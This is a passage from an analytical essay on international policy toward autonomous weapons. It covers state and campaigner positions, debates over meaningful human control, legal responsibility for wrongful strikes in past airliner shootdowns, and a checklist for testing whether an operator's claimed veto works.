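The United States holds that existing law governs these weapons and that states should agree on good practice instead of a treaty. It has argued in Geneva that autonomy can reduce civilian harm, for example by making weapons more accurate, and that a ban could prevent such improvements. At the November conference it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Non-binding rules are easier to update, but a government can drop them without breaking any law, as the order to revise the American directive shows.

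Russia also considers existing law sufficient and resists binding rules. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. An outside reviewer would then have no common standard for judging a Russian claim that a weapon was under control.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapons in service. It distinguishes unacceptable weapons, which nobody can stop, from acceptable ones, which remain under human control. This lets China take a humanitarian position while giving up little military capability. If a nominal veto were enough to make a weapon acceptable, the distinction would depend on the claim that a human can actually stop the weapon, which is what a reviewer needs to test.

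Campaigners count more than 120 states that favour a binding instrument. Many of these states support a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons people cannot adequately control and regulate the rest. They argue that voluntary principles won't restrain a government that fears falling behind its rivals. Support for talks is even broader. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for consultations in New York, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

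The ICRC wants binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons because governments interpret their existing duties so differently. Its president and the UN secretary-general jointly appealed in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty. It objects to letting machines decide to kill people, however accurate the machines are, because this would reduce a person to sensor data.

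Many campaigners want to move the negotiations to a forum without a consensus rule. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this successfully, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Leaving the CCW would probably produce stronger rules sooner, but without some of the governments most likely to build the weapons. A treaty could still influence those governments by making the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. Members can also leave a treaty, and in 2025 several European states bordering Russia decided to withdraw from the one on mines.

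### Should rules require human control at all?

Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and psychologists have documented many biases in human judgement. A machine without these weaknesses might follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

The record of air defence crews supports Heller's description of people. But a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the machine can still prevent some of its mistakes. In the earlier example, the operator warned to distrust the machine refused about 50 sound recommendations but also stopped four of the machine's five errors. Whether stopping those errors is worth the refusals depends on the mission, so comparing the accuracy of people and machines isn't enough to decide whether a rule should require a reviewer.

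*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the 2025 answer to Heller, criticises reasoning that is too favourable to technology. This criticism is fair to the extent that Heller compares real soldiers with machines that nobody has yet tested in war. A better comparison would test a machine and a trained crew on the same cases, including ones outside the machine's training data. It would also have to consider how errors spread, because a software fault can affect every weapon that runs the same version, whereas one gunner's panic affects one gun.

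A legal objection is that no general rule requires a person to approve each attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but doesn't specify how close to the strike the decision must be. This is a good reply to the claim that existing law already requires a human in the loop. It has less force against a new treaty, because the negotiators are deciding whether to add such a requirement.

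Human involvement can also make a fast system worse, as the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues about ships' self-defence systems in the War on the Rocks essay. Douer and Meyer's experiment also suggests that human involvement can worsen results, since the weak inspectors would have done better by always following the accurate aid. Davidovic's *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) identifies five common purposes for human control and argues that designers must decide which they are pursuing before they can choose the right arrangement.

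If the only purpose of human control is accuracy, a rule should drop the operator wherever tests show that the machine does better alone. If the purpose is to ensure that someone is responsible, or that a moral agent makes the decision to kill, making the machine more accurate doesn't achieve it. An operator who can't affect the outcome serves neither purpose, because they neither improve accuracy nor make the decision. A rule that states its purpose would make it easier to see when the operator doesn't serve it.

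### Who answers for a wrong strike

The statement in NOTUS places responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". But it may be hard to hold either criminally responsible for an individual wrong strike. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, which an operator who had four seconds to catch a machine's error and missed it would lack. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this doesn't cover a weapon's errors, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charge someone who knowingly sent an indiscriminate weapon into a town.

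The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensation helps families, but paying it doesn't establish who should have prevented the error.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns that operators can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood the condition of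 the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them.

Air defence only partly fits this account. Official accounts of the shootdown by the Vincennes emphasised human error, but the United States disciplined nobody for the shootdown or for the Patriot launches of 2003.

Courts assigned blame differently in the other two airliner cases. In 2023 an Iranian court gave the commander of the Tor-M1 that destroyed Flight 752 the longest sentence of ten defendants. It found that he had fired against orders, but victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. If he did defy orders, he was in control and Elish's term does not apply. But if he was alone with a poor radar picture and no working line to headquarters, the people who had left the airspace open also bore much of the responsibility. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in obtaining and deploying the Buk that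 destroyed Flight 17, although investigators had not identified the crew that fired it.

A nominal veto increases the risk of a moral crumple zone because it links a specific person to every attack. After a wrong strike, officials can say that the operator could have stopped it. To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know who set the target profile, who approved the staffing and training, who chose automatic mode, and what the operator saw in the time available.

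### A checklist for a claimed veto

The table lists questions for a reviewer who has been told that an operator can stop a particular weapon. The reviewer should answer them separately for each mode and each kind of mission, since a gun may pass this review for use in the empty ocean but fail it for use in a busy strait.

| Question | Evidence needed | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| What does one human decision cover? | Written procedures, and logs that connect each approval or activation to the objects attacked | One decision permits attacks without clear limits on target, area and time |
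| What happens if the operator does nothing? | A demonstration in every mode with nobody touching the controls | A weapon described as having a human in the loop fires |
| Is there enough time? | Recorded decision windows at the busiest moment, minus all delays, and the time trained operators need for the same cases | Operators need longer than they have |
| Does the order to stop arrive? | Timed stop orders with and without jamming, and the rule for a lost link | Orders given within the window fail to stop the attack, or the weapon selects a new target while nobody can reach it |
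| Can the operator check the machine's conclusion? | The actual displays, and a source of information that doesn't depend on the same software | The operator sees only a label or a score |
| Does the operator catch mistakes? | Tests that mix realistic planted errors with sound recommendations at combat speed | The operator misses more errors than a limit set before the test, or stops sound and wrong attacks at about the same rate |
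| Is the operator free to refuse? | Orders, training records and the treatment of people who have refused | The operator needs permission to stop an attack, or expects punishment for a reasonable refusal |
| Who can change the mode? | The names of authorised officers, a log of changes, and a display that shows the current mode | The mode can change without a named person's decision, or the crew can lose track of it |
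| Are the tests up to date? | New tests after significant changes to software, sensors, training or mission | The armed force relies on results from a different version or setting |
| Can investigators reconstruct a strike? | Working recorders, the machine's data and the names of those who set its limits | The data are missing, or the records identify only the operator |

If a system fails on time, the stop order or the ability to check, the operator cannot reliably prevent a wrong attack, however well the system does elsewhere. The weapon may still be lawful and useful, but the commander has to justify its use by its tested performance and the limits set before launch, rather than by the operator's veto. If a system fails on records, the veto may still work, but nobody can prove afterwards that it did.

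The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado might have passed the question about time, but it would have failed the one about the ability to check and probably the one about planted errors. The battalion involved in the F-18 shootdown would have failed two other questions, because its tactical director seems to have lost track of the mode and its data recorders were reportedly not working.

Armed forces will keep much of this evidence secret, and they have good reason to hide response times and weaknesses to jamming. A government could give the evidence to reviewers who have security clearance but don't answer to the programme that built the weapon. The reviewers could publish which checks the weapon passed, for which kinds of mission, and when they last tested it, but not the measurements.
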